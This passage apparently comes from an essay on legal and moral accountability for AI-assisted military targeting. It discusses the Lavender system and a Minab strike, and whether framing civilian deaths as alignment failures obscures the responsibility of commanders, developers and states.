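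Woodcock and Dorsey raise a related concern that if rapid, large-scale targeting becomes normal, lawyers may start to judge what is "reasonable" or "feasible" by that pace. A two-minute check might then seem unreasonably slow only because everyone else takes 20 seconds. They stress that the legal duties remain in force, so one reply is to judge feasibility by what an army could have done at a slower pace it was free to choose.

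### Whether the language of alignment hides responsibility

Describing civilian deaths as an alignment failure can make them sound like a technical accident. Radeljić (2026), in *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza*, argues that AI lets states deny intent and blame mass casualties on algorithmic errors. Designers, data engineers, military staff and politicians share the responsibility, and none of them fully accepts it. Israel denies committing genocide, but Radeljić's point about blame does not depend on that charge. Some early reports on Minab blamed a chatbot, which drew attention away from the people who maintained the database and chose the pace of the attack.

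The best reply to Radeljić's criticism is that a careful alignment analysis identifies people's decisions. Developers reportedly included civil defence workers in Lavender's training data, officers chose the cut-off score, and generals set the casualty ceiling. An investigator can question each of them. Kolt and colleagues state that designing a system to comply with the law does not absolve its developer or user. The criticism applies to accounts that stop at the software, but is much weaker against those that examine who chose the proxy and who knew about its errors.

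The law also has ways to assign responsibility. Pacholska argues that military AI may complicate individual responsibility but raises no unique problems for state responsibility. A state therefore cannot escape responsibility for an unlawful strike by proving that its software malfunctioned. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, want courts to apply command responsibility to AI target selection. Under that doctrine, commanders can be liable for subordinates' crimes that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. A program cannot commit a crime as a subordinate can, so prosecutors might still have to prove that a person committed one. *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) disputes the claim that mistakes in war, whether or not AI caused them, will always leave gaps in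 accountability.

A lack of evidence may be a bigger obstacle than legal doctrine. Woodcock and Dorsey argue that AI leaves legal responsibility in place but makes it harder to trace what information was available and who ignored it. Both are still unclear in the Minab case.
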